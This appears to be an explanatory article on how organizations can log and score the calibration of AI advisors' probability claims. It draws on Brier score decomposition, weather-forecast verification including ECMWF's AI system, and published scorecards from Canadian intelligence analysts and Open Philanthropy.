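# Tracking the calibration of AI advisors inside organizations

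## What does it mean to track an AI advisor's calibration?

An AI advisor is any AI system whose claims or recommendations people in an organization use to make decisions. Tracking its calibration means recording the probability it gives for each claim, waiting to learn which claims were true, and checking whether the probabilities match how often the claims were true. If about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true, people can rely on that figure as stated. If its probabilities are consistently too high or too low, people can still learn how often its 70% claims are true and adjust for the difference.

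Meteorologists have long tracked the calibration of their forecasts, but the practice is much less common elsewhere. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, observed that intelligence organizations seldom keep such a record, partly because analysts seldom give numerical probabilities and partly because nobody routinely notes how the predicted events turned out. The practice is newer still for AI systems. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes software that would collect someone's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and have a language model score them. One suggested version would run inside an organization and show managers whose predictions are worth listening to. The proposal has some early prototypes, but it was meant more for human speakers than for AI systems. Rao, Keller and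 colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and concluded that best practices for monitoring AI systems in use are only beginning to form.

A purchasing department might have a few hundred open orders. Every Monday, an AI advisor reads the suppliers' emails, shipping notices and past delivery records, and gives each order a probability of arriving late, such as 90% for castings from one foundry and 30% for cable from another firm. The buyers use these probabilities to decide which suppliers to call and where to hold extra stock. When the goods arrive weeks or months later, the department learns which orders were late.

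Companies try to predict supplier delays. *Investigating the Potential of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Gabellini, Regattieri and colleagues, 2025), which uses delivery data from an Italian automotive company, lists eight earlier studies of such delays. Each study predicted either "late" or "on time", or a single number of days. None gave the probabilities needed to check calibration.

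"This order will arrive late" is a claim, a statement that people can later judge true or false. The 90% is its stated probability. Settlement means deciding whether the claim proved true, by a rule that the department fixes beforehand. The rule settles unclear cases, such as an order that comes one day after its due date or with only four of its five pallets. The department might count an order as late when the full quantity has not passed the dock scanner by the second working day after the date on the purchase order. If somebody writes the rule after the delivery, they can choose one that makes the advisor look good or bad.

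A clearer example comes from Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), who asked language models in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* whether a country or product would suffer a supply shock in the following month. A shock was a rise in a disruption index of at least one standard deviation of its earlier monthly changes. For furniture in October 2025, the threshold was a rise of 0.35, so the next month's index settles whether a shock occurred.

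The department keeps a claim log, a dated record of each claim with its stated probability, context, model version and settlement rules. From the log it computes a scorecard, a running summary of how settled claims compare with their stated probabilities. It also needs the base rate, the share of all claims of a given kind that prove true. If 20 of 100 orders arrive late, the base rate of lateness is 20%.

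### Calibration and discrimination

The outcome of a single claim shows very little about an advisor's calibration. If a well-calibrated advisor gives orders a 70% chance of being late, about three in ten should still arrive on time. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather forecasting specialists, therefore tells forecasters to judge probabilities in sets.

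An advisor is calibrated over a set of claims if its stated probabilities match how often those claims prove true. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability should prove true. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, even though those probabilities don't help anyone tell which answers are right. Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to those that prove false.

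An advisor can have perfect calibration but no discrimination, or perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose two hypothetical advisors judge the same 100 orders, of which 20 arrive late. Advisor A gives every order a 20% chance of arriving late. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a buyer decide which supplier to call because it rates every order the same. Advisor B gives 60% to each of the 20 orders that turn out late and 50% to each of the 80 that arrive on time. It discriminates perfectly, since it ranks every late order above every on-time order, but it is poorly calibrated, since none of the orders it rated at 50% was late.

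Suppose that express freight costs $3,000 an order and always prevents a delay, and that a late order costs $10,000 in lost production. Express freight is then worth buying when the chance of lateness exceeds 30%. Buyers who take A's numbers at face value never buy it and lose $200,000 on 20 late orders. Buyers who take B's numbers at face value buy it for all 100 orders, which costs $300,000. A department with a log of B's past claims would do better than either group, because it would have noticed that the orders B put at 60% came late and the orders B put at 50% came on time. It would buy express freight only for the 20 orders that would otherwise be late, at a cost of $60,000.

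Adjusting stated probabilities in this way, using a rule learned from the advisor's past record, is called recalibration. It can correct B but not A, because A's orders all carry the same 20%, and any rule would change them all to the same new number. No real advisor is as simple a case as B, and a rule learned from last year's claims may fail on this year's. Still, a lack of discrimination is usually a more serious fault than poor calibration, which can be corrected with a good log.

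### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual way to put both properties into one number is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of settled claims, $p_i$ is the stated probability of claim $i$, and $y_i$ is its outcome. A lower score is better. A score of zero means the advisor gave 100% to every claim that proved true and 0% to the rest. An advisor that gives 50% to every claim scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

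The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out step by step. Put all claims with the same stated probability $p_k$ into one group, let $q_k$ be the share of that group that proved true, and let $w_k$ be the group's share of all claims. Within the group, a fraction $q_k$ of the claims has the squared gap $(p_k-1)^2$ and the rest has $p_k^2$. The average is

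$$q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first term on the right is the group's calibration error. The second is the scatter that remains inside the group even if its stated probability is exactly right. Averaged over all groups, that scatter equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the spread of the $q_k$ around the base rate $\bar y$, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

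Weather services call the last two terms "resolution" and "reliability". The plainer names are close to those in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020).

Suppose the purchasing advisor has 20 settled claims. It gave ten of them a 90% probability, and seven of those proved true. It gave the other ten a 30% probability, and three of those proved true. In total, ten of the 20 claims proved true, so the base rate is 0.5.

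| Stated probability | Claims | Proved true | Squared gap between share true and base rate | Squared gap between stated probability and share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 | (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04 | (0.3 − 0.3)² = 0 |
| Average | | | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Outcome uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.23. Adding up the 20 squared gaps gives 4.6, and dividing by 20 again gives 0.23.

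The 0.25 belongs to the orders, and no advisor can change it. It is also the score of a forecaster who knows the base rate and gives it every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) takes that as the mark to beat: a forecast is useful if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration. This advisor passes, by 0.02. Had it given 70% in place of 90%, it would have scored 0.21 with no better knowledge of the suppliers. (Ten claims a group are of course far too few to establish any of this about a real advisor.)

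The discrimination term ignores direction. If three of the claims at 90% had proved true and seven of those at 30%, the term would still be 0.04, because the groups would differ by as much as before. Miscalibration, however, would be 0.26, and the score would be a very poor 0.47.

The total alone can mislead. Of the two invented advisors, A has no information beyond the base rate and scores 0.16, while B picks out every late order and scores 0.232. Anyone choosing by the total would keep A and discard B, which could have saved the department most of its losses.

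Total scores are also hard to compare between kinds of claims, because a low score is easier to get when the event is rare. Of the test questions used by Turtel and colleagues, 10.4% ended in a supply shock, compared with 14.9% in the earlier period. A forecaster who always gave 14.9% would have no discrimination, an outcome uncertainty of 0.104 × 0.896 = 0.093 and a miscalibration of (0.149 − 0.104)² = 0.002. These add up to 0.095, the score that Turtel and colleagues report for this baseline. The baseline requires no skill, yet its score looks far better than 0.23.

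GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was given recent news on each question, scored 0.120, worse than the fixed number. Among the tenth of questions it rated most likely to end in a shock, 8.7% did, slightly below the rate for all questions. Turtel and colleagues, who work for a company that trains forecasting models, got the best score, 0.079, with their own model. GPT-5 has since had successors, so these results don't establish how current models perform, but they do show that an advisor can read the news fluently and still score worse than a single figure from last year's records.

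Squaring the gaps makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. This means that a forecaster who believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true should expect a worse score from stating any number other than 70%. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, another number might have an equally good expected score, but none would have a better one.

The plain gap, without the square, fails this test because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% and states it can expect an average gap of 0.42, while stating 100% lowers the expected gap to 0.30. With squared gaps, the honest forecast averages 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so the honest forecast scores better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The choice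 of score matters even if an AI advisor has no wish to game it, because the score can be used in training. Turtel and colleagues used the logarithmic score, another proper rule, as their model's reward. The plain gap would have pushed the model toward 0% and 100%.

### Why a benchmark cannot replace a scorecard

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which a developer or buyer gives a model before anyone relies on it. Its advantages over a scorecard are that results are available within hours, every model gets the same questions, and the conditions are known. An organization might therefore hope to judge a model's calibration from its published benchmark results instead of keeping a log.

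Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

A published calibration figure would be of limited use, because calibration depends on both the advisor and the questions it is asked. Advisor A, which always gives a 20% chance that an order will be late, is perfectly calibrated at a plant where 20% of orders are late, but is off by 15 percentage points at a plant where 35% are late. The case mix, meaning the composition of the questions by topic, difficulty and time horizon, differs between organizations and from any benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes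 that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

The purchasing advisor consists of a model, the department's prompt, its supplier files and whatever the buyers type in, and a scorecard measures how they perform together. This combination changes over time, often without the department's doing, when the vendor updates the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical health system reviewing the past output of an AI note-writing assistant. The reviewers need to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were active at each patient encounter, and they would have to piece this together from vendor documents, tracking tools and e-mail threads.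 A claim log avoids that search by storing the version with each claim.

Fixed test questions are still useful alongside the log. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which concerns models that label texts for researchers, recommends rerunning a fixed set whenever the provider, model version or settings change. A purchasing department could do the same with last year's orders without waiting for new deliveries, but it would have to make sure the new model had not already seen the outcomes of those orders.

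The remaining difference from a benchmark is that people act on the advisor's claims. A purchasing department might pay for express freight because the advisor is 90% confident in a claim, and it can lose money if the claim is wrong. The fact that people act on these claims is the reason to keep a scorecard, and a large part of why keeping one is hard.

### Four obstacles

Some outcomes come late or never. If an order is due in six months, the department must act until then on advice that it cannot yet test. People also check selectively. If buyers look up delivery dates only for orders that caused trouble, the log will show a much higher rate of late delivery than the true one, a distortion known as verification bias. Decisions can also alter outcomes. When a buyer reads that a delay is 90% likely, pays for express freight and gets the castings on time, the log records a false alarm for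 what may have been a good warning. Base rates change too, as they did between the two periods that Turtel and colleagues studied, so probabilities that matched the frequencies last year can be too high this year even if the advisor is the same.

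## How do weather services verify their forecasts, including those made by AI?

These obstacles affect weather services less than most organizations, and meteorologists have debated in print how to check forecasts since the 1880s. The debate began with a mistake that any department could also make with an AI advisor.

### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes. Twice a day Finley studied the weather maps and judged whether conditions in each of 18 districts favored a tornado over the next 8 or 16 hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table. (This is the Allan Murphy who split the Brier score into three parts.)

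| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6% for the whole table. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

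Gilbert proposed a score that leaves out the 2,680 easy, correct forecasts of "no tornado". It divides the 28 hits by the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both. Gilbert also subtracted the hits expected by luck (100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8) from both numbers, which gives 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 55%, and subtracted the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, 2.6%, which gives 0.523. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on both measures. Peirce's score is much higher because it divides the 72 false alarms by 2,752 quiet periods, so they barely reduce it.

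Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his all-clears. Much of the trouble was that he could only answer yes or no. If "yes" means 100% and "no" means 0%, the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, where lower is better. That is nearly twice the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado. Reading them as 28% and 0.9% instead lowers the score to 0.0153, which is 14% better than the 0.0179 for always forecasting the base rate. The 14% is inflated, because the two percentages come from the same outcomes used to score them. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle arrived at the same figure with a different formula in 1885, 65 years before Brier's paper.

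Finley cautioned that the tornado reports came from some 800 stations, too few to cover the districts, and were still incomplete when the paper went to print. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Rain in percentages

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, which was slow to give the public probability forecasts. *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* (1965) describes a trial in which the duty forecaster in Philadelphia gave rain probabilities four times a day for two years, starting in February 1963. The nationwide program followed in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*. That review calls meteorology unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that can be evaluated in detail.

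Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programs that weather forecasters can state calibrated probabilities. These results don't separate the effect of daily feedback on calibration from the effects of good guidance and long training.

Meteorologists also compare each Brier score with that of a simple baseline:

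$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse. Murphy and Winkler's sample of official rain forecasts had a skill of about 31% relative to the base rate.

The choice of baseline can change how skillful a forecaster appears. In *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, Glahn (2004) warns against judging a season of temperature forecasts against the average for the whole season, because a forecaster then gets a very high score just for knowing that some months are warmer than others. Similarly, a purchasing advisor judged against a full-year average would score very high if it knew only that deliveries run late every December. Glahn also argues that a fair baseline for a human forecaster uses the historical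 record, which was available at the time, rather than the average of outcomes that had not yet happened.

Commercial forecasts have been less dependable. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim checked 169,163 rain probabilities that The Weather Channel published on its website between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts covered 42 places in the United States and ranged from the same day to nine days ahead. The company kept no archive, so Bickel and Kim had to copy the forecasts from the site at the same time every day. They started with 50 places and dropped eight whose nearest weather station was more than ten miles away.

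The Weather Channel's most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, issued 4,930 times, but it rained in only 5.5% of those cases. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were close enough to use at face value. The company also seemed to avoid forecasting 50%. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, although nobody can justify such firm numbers at that range. Skill fell from 36% on the same day to almost nothing at seven days and −12% at eight, so a user planning eight days ahead would have done better with the local average.

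Bickel and Kim asked the company how it made the forecasts, and the answer explains much of the pattern. Human forecasters rarely changed anything beyond day six, so the worst numbers came straight from the computer. At shorter range the forecasters added a good deal of skill. They edited the description rather than the probability, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probability to fit. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, and the software appears to have treated all dry figures as nearly the same. An AI advisor whose vendor turns phrases such as "low risk" into percentages could have the same fault, and a user would find it only by comparing the percentages with outcomes.

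### Physics and AI on one scorecard

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, now runs two forecasting systems. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) solves the equations of atmospheric physics. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has learned how one state of the atmosphere follows another from decades of past weather. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the AI system ran four times a day in a public test from October 2023 and became operational in February 2025. Even after this testing, ECMWF had to issue a new version in August 2025 to correct a fault in the rain forecasts.

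Both systems also exist as ensembles, sets of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or include random variation. If rain falls in 35 of 50, the ensemble's probability of rain is 70%. For quantities such as temperature, ECMWF uses the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to every possible threshold at once:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz$$

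Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, $y$ is the value that occurred, and the indicator is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $z$, the expression in brackets is the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

ECMWF publishes the comparisons as large colored grids. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) includes one that covers two forecasts a day from March 2024 to March 2025, with the same dates for both ensembles. Each grid has a row for each variable and height and a column for each region and type of score, divided into small cells for each lead time. A cell is blue if the system being tested did better than the one it is compared with, and red if it did worse. A frame marks a statistically significant difference. On ECMWF's *Scorecard* for early 2026, which compares two versions of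 the AI system across 11 regions, readers can choose between a 95% and a 99.7% significance level. The stricter level is useful because, in a grid with hundreds of cells, about one in 20 would pass the 95% test by chance even if the two systems were equally good.

The AI system is more accurate in most of these comparisons. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors in the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead, are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based system. For rain, it gives between half a day and a full day of extra warning. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* found that AI models also underestimated the strongest winds in storms outside the tropics, even at short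 range, while IFS showed no such bias. For people who need forecasts mainly for storm warnings, a lower average error may not make up for this weakness.

Lang and Magnusson found two other areas where the AI ensemble performed worse. One was temperature at a pressure of 100 hPa, roughly 16 kilometers up. A new version introduced in May 2026 seems to have largely fixed this. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that at such heights the new single forecast keeps its skill three days longer than the old one.

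The other was wind speed ten meters above the ground, for which the evidence conflicts. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles at 9,246 stations around the world in the autumn of 2025. The physics-based system was better at every lead time, by about 4%. Yet in October 2025 ECMWF's advisory committee of national weather services noted that the AI led for wind speed, especially over Europe and over flat terrain. An earlier ECMWF scorecard also showed the AI ahead in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the difference may come from the period and the choice of stations.

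Both systems did worse at these stations than a baseline made from each station's last 50 readings. Kocsis and Baran then recalibrated both systems with a correction fitted to their forecasts from the previous 60 days. The corrected forecasts beat the baseline up to day 11. The correction also nearly closed the gap between AI and physics, leaving physics clearly ahead only for the first several days.

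The AI's confidence also depended on which variable it was forecasting. Its raw ensemble was too narrow for wind at the stations, which means it was overconfident, but Lang and Magnusson found it too wide for several variables higher in the atmosphere. A single calibration figure for AIFS would hide both errors.

### Which truth?

ECMWF scores its forecasts against station observations and against its analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at every grid point. Station observations are direct measurements, but stations are unevenly spread and each measures only one point, while a forecast describes a grid square 9 kilometers wide in the physics-based system and about 31 in the AI system. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that this mismatch between point and grid square can account for most of the apparent error at short range.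 The analysis has no gaps, but ECMWF builds it by combining observations with a short forecast from its own physics-based model, so it is not independent of the forecasts it is used to test.

Scoring forecasts against observations instead of an analysis can reverse a ranking. When Lang and Magnusson score an AI ensemble and a physics-based one against the analysis, the AI ensemble looks worse in the first days of the forecast, but this deficit disappears when they use observations. A similar problem affects comparisons between weather centers. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECMWF does not lead for low-level tropical winds two days ahead when each center uses its own analysis as truth, but has the smallest overall error against observations. Using each center's own analysis favors a center whose analysis and forecasts are equally smooth,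 because neither contains the small features that might differ between them.

The reference can also change while the forecasts are in use. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system, including its treatment of snow on sea ice, which changed the analysis. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the new AI version, scored against the new analysis, with the old version, scored against the old one. The new version's Arctic temperature errors were up to 30% larger. But when both versions were started from the new analysis and scored against it, the new version did better. Against observations, the new AI ensemble still generally beat the upgraded physics-based system in the Arctic.

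A purchasing department faces the same choice. It could check the advisor's claims against the supplier's online portal, which covers every order, or against its own dock scanner. If the advisor also uses the portal, it can repeat the portal's mistakes and have them scored as correct. The scanner is the better record to check against, even if somebody has to track down the missing scans.

### Conditions that an ordinary organization lacks

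The most obvious advantage of weather services is that they soon learn whether a forecast was right. ECMWF can check a 15-day forecast after 15 days, while a buyer may wait six months for a delivery and a board may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was wise.

Weather services also have far more forecasts to check. Bickel and Kim counted a probability as miscalibrated if the observed frequency fell outside a 99% range around it. With 4,930 forecasts of 20%, that range extends only 1.5 percentage points either way, so an observed frequency of 5.5% is far outside it. If an advisor gave 50 orders a 20% chance of arriving late, the range would extend almost 15 points either way. Even if only three orders arrived late, the department could not rule out that the advisor was calibrated.

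Weather stations record rainfall whatever the forecast was, and people's reactions to the forecast do not affect the rain. Deliveries meet the first condition fairly well if the scanner records every order, although there are no records for suppliers the department turned down. They fail the second whenever a buyer reads a warning and pays for express freight, since this can change when the order arrives.

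A fixed baseline is much easier to arrange. ECMWF compares its current forecasts with those from ERA5, a system it keeps unchanged while it improves the main model. When its rain forecasts began to get worse in 2022, the ERA5 forecasts got worse too, which suggested that the weather had become harder to predict, not that the model had a fault. Apparent improvements need the same check. The average three-day error in the position of tropical cyclones recently fell to a record low of just under 150 kilometers, but Haiden and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a more predictable season. A purchasing department could get much the same protection by adding a column to its claim log for each supplier's late-delivery rate in the previous year, calculated by a rule that stays the same when the advisor changes.

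## What happened when advisory organizations scored their own predictions?

Advisory organizations usually make predictions about single events, such as whether a country will start a war or a charity will open an office, and a person has to judge how each one turned out. Three organizations have published scorecards of their forecasts: a Canadian government intelligence unit and the grantmakers Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and GiveWell. All the forecasters were people, so the results don't show how well calibrated AI systems are.

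### Canadian intelligence forecasts

The Canadian scorecard began as quality control by one manager, Alan Barnes. He ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials. David Mandel, a behavioral scientist, recalled in Policy Options that Barnes gave the analysts a fixed list of phrases with a number for each, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but readers saw only the words. Barnes was already recording whether the predicted events happened when he and Mandel met and decided to turn the work into a study.

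Mandel and Barnes started with every judgment in the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011, the work of 15 analysts, and narrowed the set in steps.

| Judgments remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| With a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| With a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| By a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

The first step removed forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely" and explanations of past or current events. The second removed the 16% of forecasts that relied on words such as "could" or "might", which had no number on Barnes's list.

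Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. Nobody had written rules for this in advance, so if a forecast gave no date, the experts inferred one from the report. Each expert judged a separate set, but both also judged the same 50 forecasts as a check and agreed on 90%. Disagreement on 10% is a lot for a study in which only 6% of forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, although some of the disagreements may have been over whether an outcome was clear at all.

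The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Outcome uncertainty was 0.240, discrimination 0.182 and miscalibration 0.016. Their skill relative to the base rate was therefore 69%, more than twice that of Murphy and Winkler's rain forecasts. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Likely events happened more often than they forecast, and unlikely events less often. They were more underconfident on forecasts that experts rated as harder or more important to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they must defend their work to managers and skeptical officials, but they did not test this explanation.

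Leaving out some forecasts might have made the score look better than it should. About 20% of the forecasts with numeric probabilities had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the wording was loose and events could be read either way. Mandel and Barnes added these back, counting a partial non-occurrence as 0.25, an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial occurrence as 0.75, and the score rose to 0.090. In another check, they assigned a 50% probability to the forecasts without numbers and got 0.097. The first check is lenient, because an outcome of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from a forecast. Even so, for the analysts to do no better than the base rate, the 381 ambiguous forecasts would need an average score of about 0.90, which would mean being almost certain and wrong nearly every time.

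A more serious objection is that the questions may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, noted that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, and that 96% looked less than a year ahead. The experts also rated difficulty after the events, when it is hard to remember how uncertain they had seemed. Tetlock and Mellers had won a US government forecasting tournament, and their best teams achieved similar scores over similar periods. This makes the Canadian figure believable but doesn't show how hard the questions were.

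In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) used 3,622 forecasts to examine the objection that easy questions explained the good results. They translated verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers, but could not do so for 1,609 of the forecasts (44%), compared with 16% in the first, smaller study. The remaining forecasts again showed good discrimination, good calibration and underconfidence. The most prominent judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95%, which ought to include the easiest questions, discriminated less well than the others. Easy questions are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though a confident forecast is not always an easy one, and neither comparison shows whether these questions were easier than those in other studies.

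The lack of numbers also affects the reports' readers. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed roughly a decade of the Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and found that accuracy drops substantially if readers supply their own meanings for the verbal terms. The score of 0.074 was calculated from the numbers in the internal versions, so officials who saw only the words may have received worse advice.

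In an American study, five analysts read intelligence reports that gave no numerical probabilities and estimated the probabilities the reports implied, so that the reports could be scored. The analysts had first made their own forecasts on the same questions. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...*, Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data and found that the analysts who forecast more accurately themselves also produced more accurate estimates from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Five readers are very few, but the reports' scores seem to reflect the readers' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

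### Correcting the analysts' caution

Because the Canadian analysts were too cautious, Mandel and Barnes tried moving their forecasts away from 50%. They used the formula

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

where $f$ is the original probability, $t$ is the new one and $a$ sets the strength of the change. If $a$ is 1, nothing changes. The best value was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and leaves 50% alone. The typical gap between forecast and frequency, calculated as the square root of the miscalibration term, fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

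The division's scale had only nine values, so Mandel and Barnes also tried a simpler remapping that moves each forecast to the nearest value on the scale. It changes 60% to 75%, 75% to 90%, and 90% to 100%, and leaves a gap of 4.6 points. Both figures come from the same forecasts that Mandel and Barnes used to choose the rule, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. The simpler version also turns "almost certain" into "certain", which allows no chance that the forecast is wrong. Mandel and Barnes advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this kind of recalibration.

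### Open Philanthropy's grant predictions

Open Philanthropy staff who recommend a grant write up the case for it on a form that has an optional table for predictions. In one prediction, a staff member gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. The organization stores the predictions in a database, and the staff member who made each one usually marks it later as true, false or not assessed.

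*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 16, 2022, of which 1,345 were due. They had judged 743 of those due (55%) as true or false. They had marked another 115 as not assessed, for example because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. The other 487 were overdue, mainly because staff often wait until a grant comes up for renewal to look back at it. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so they could be judged true but never false, since the event might still happen.

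The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. In the workshop slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto breaks the score down into outcome uncertainty (0.250), minus discrimination (0.037), plus miscalibration (0.004). Staff were well calibrated overall, but their predictions did little to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. Their discrimination was 15% of the maximum possible, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that people can become calibrated through training and reflection, but need research to improve discrimination. Staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes.

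Because the lead over the baseline is so small, the unchecked predictions matter much more than they did in Canada. The lead would vanish if the 602 predictions that were due but not judged true or false had an average score of 0.29. Correcting statistically for unchecked predictions requires knowing something about why they went unchecked, and Prieto warns against treating these as a random sample.

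### What eight predictions can show

Prieto found the organization reasonably well calibrated, except that only five of the eight predictions it rated above 90% likely came true. Prieto advised the typical forecaster to be less bold.

Suppose that each of the eight had a 90% chance of coming true, the lowest that would roughly match what the forecasters stated. The probability of five or fewer successes would be

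$$P(X \le 5) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{8}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{8-k} \approx 0.038$$

If each had a 95% chance, the probability would be only 0.006. The eight predictions are therefore some evidence of overconfidence, but they are too few to estimate its size precisely. Prieto's method, which starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, gives a 90% interval from about 35% to 83%. A true rate of 83% would mean the forecasters were slightly overconfident, while 35% would mean that most things they were nearly sure of don't happen.

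The evidence is also fragile. If one of the three failed predictions had come true, or if the person who made it had judged it more generously, the 0.038 would become 0.19. Write-ups with predictions typically had three to eight of them, so one failed grant could account for all three failures. Prieto also examined ten groups, and if each had a 3.8% chance of looking this bad by luck, the chance that at least one would is about one in three.

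The neighboring groups add only a little evidence. Of the 135 predictions given probabilities between 70% and 90%, 99 (73%) came true. If the stated probabilities averaged the midpoint of each group, about 78% should have come true, but a shortfall this large would happen by chance about one time in ten.

These figures show why the Canadian remapping should be used only on the Canadian forecasts. Of the predictions Open Philanthropy made with between 70% and 80% confidence, 94 in all, 69% came true. The remapping changes a 75% forecast to 90%, which would widen the gap between the forecast and the share that came true from about 6 points to 21.

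### Forecasters who settle their own claims

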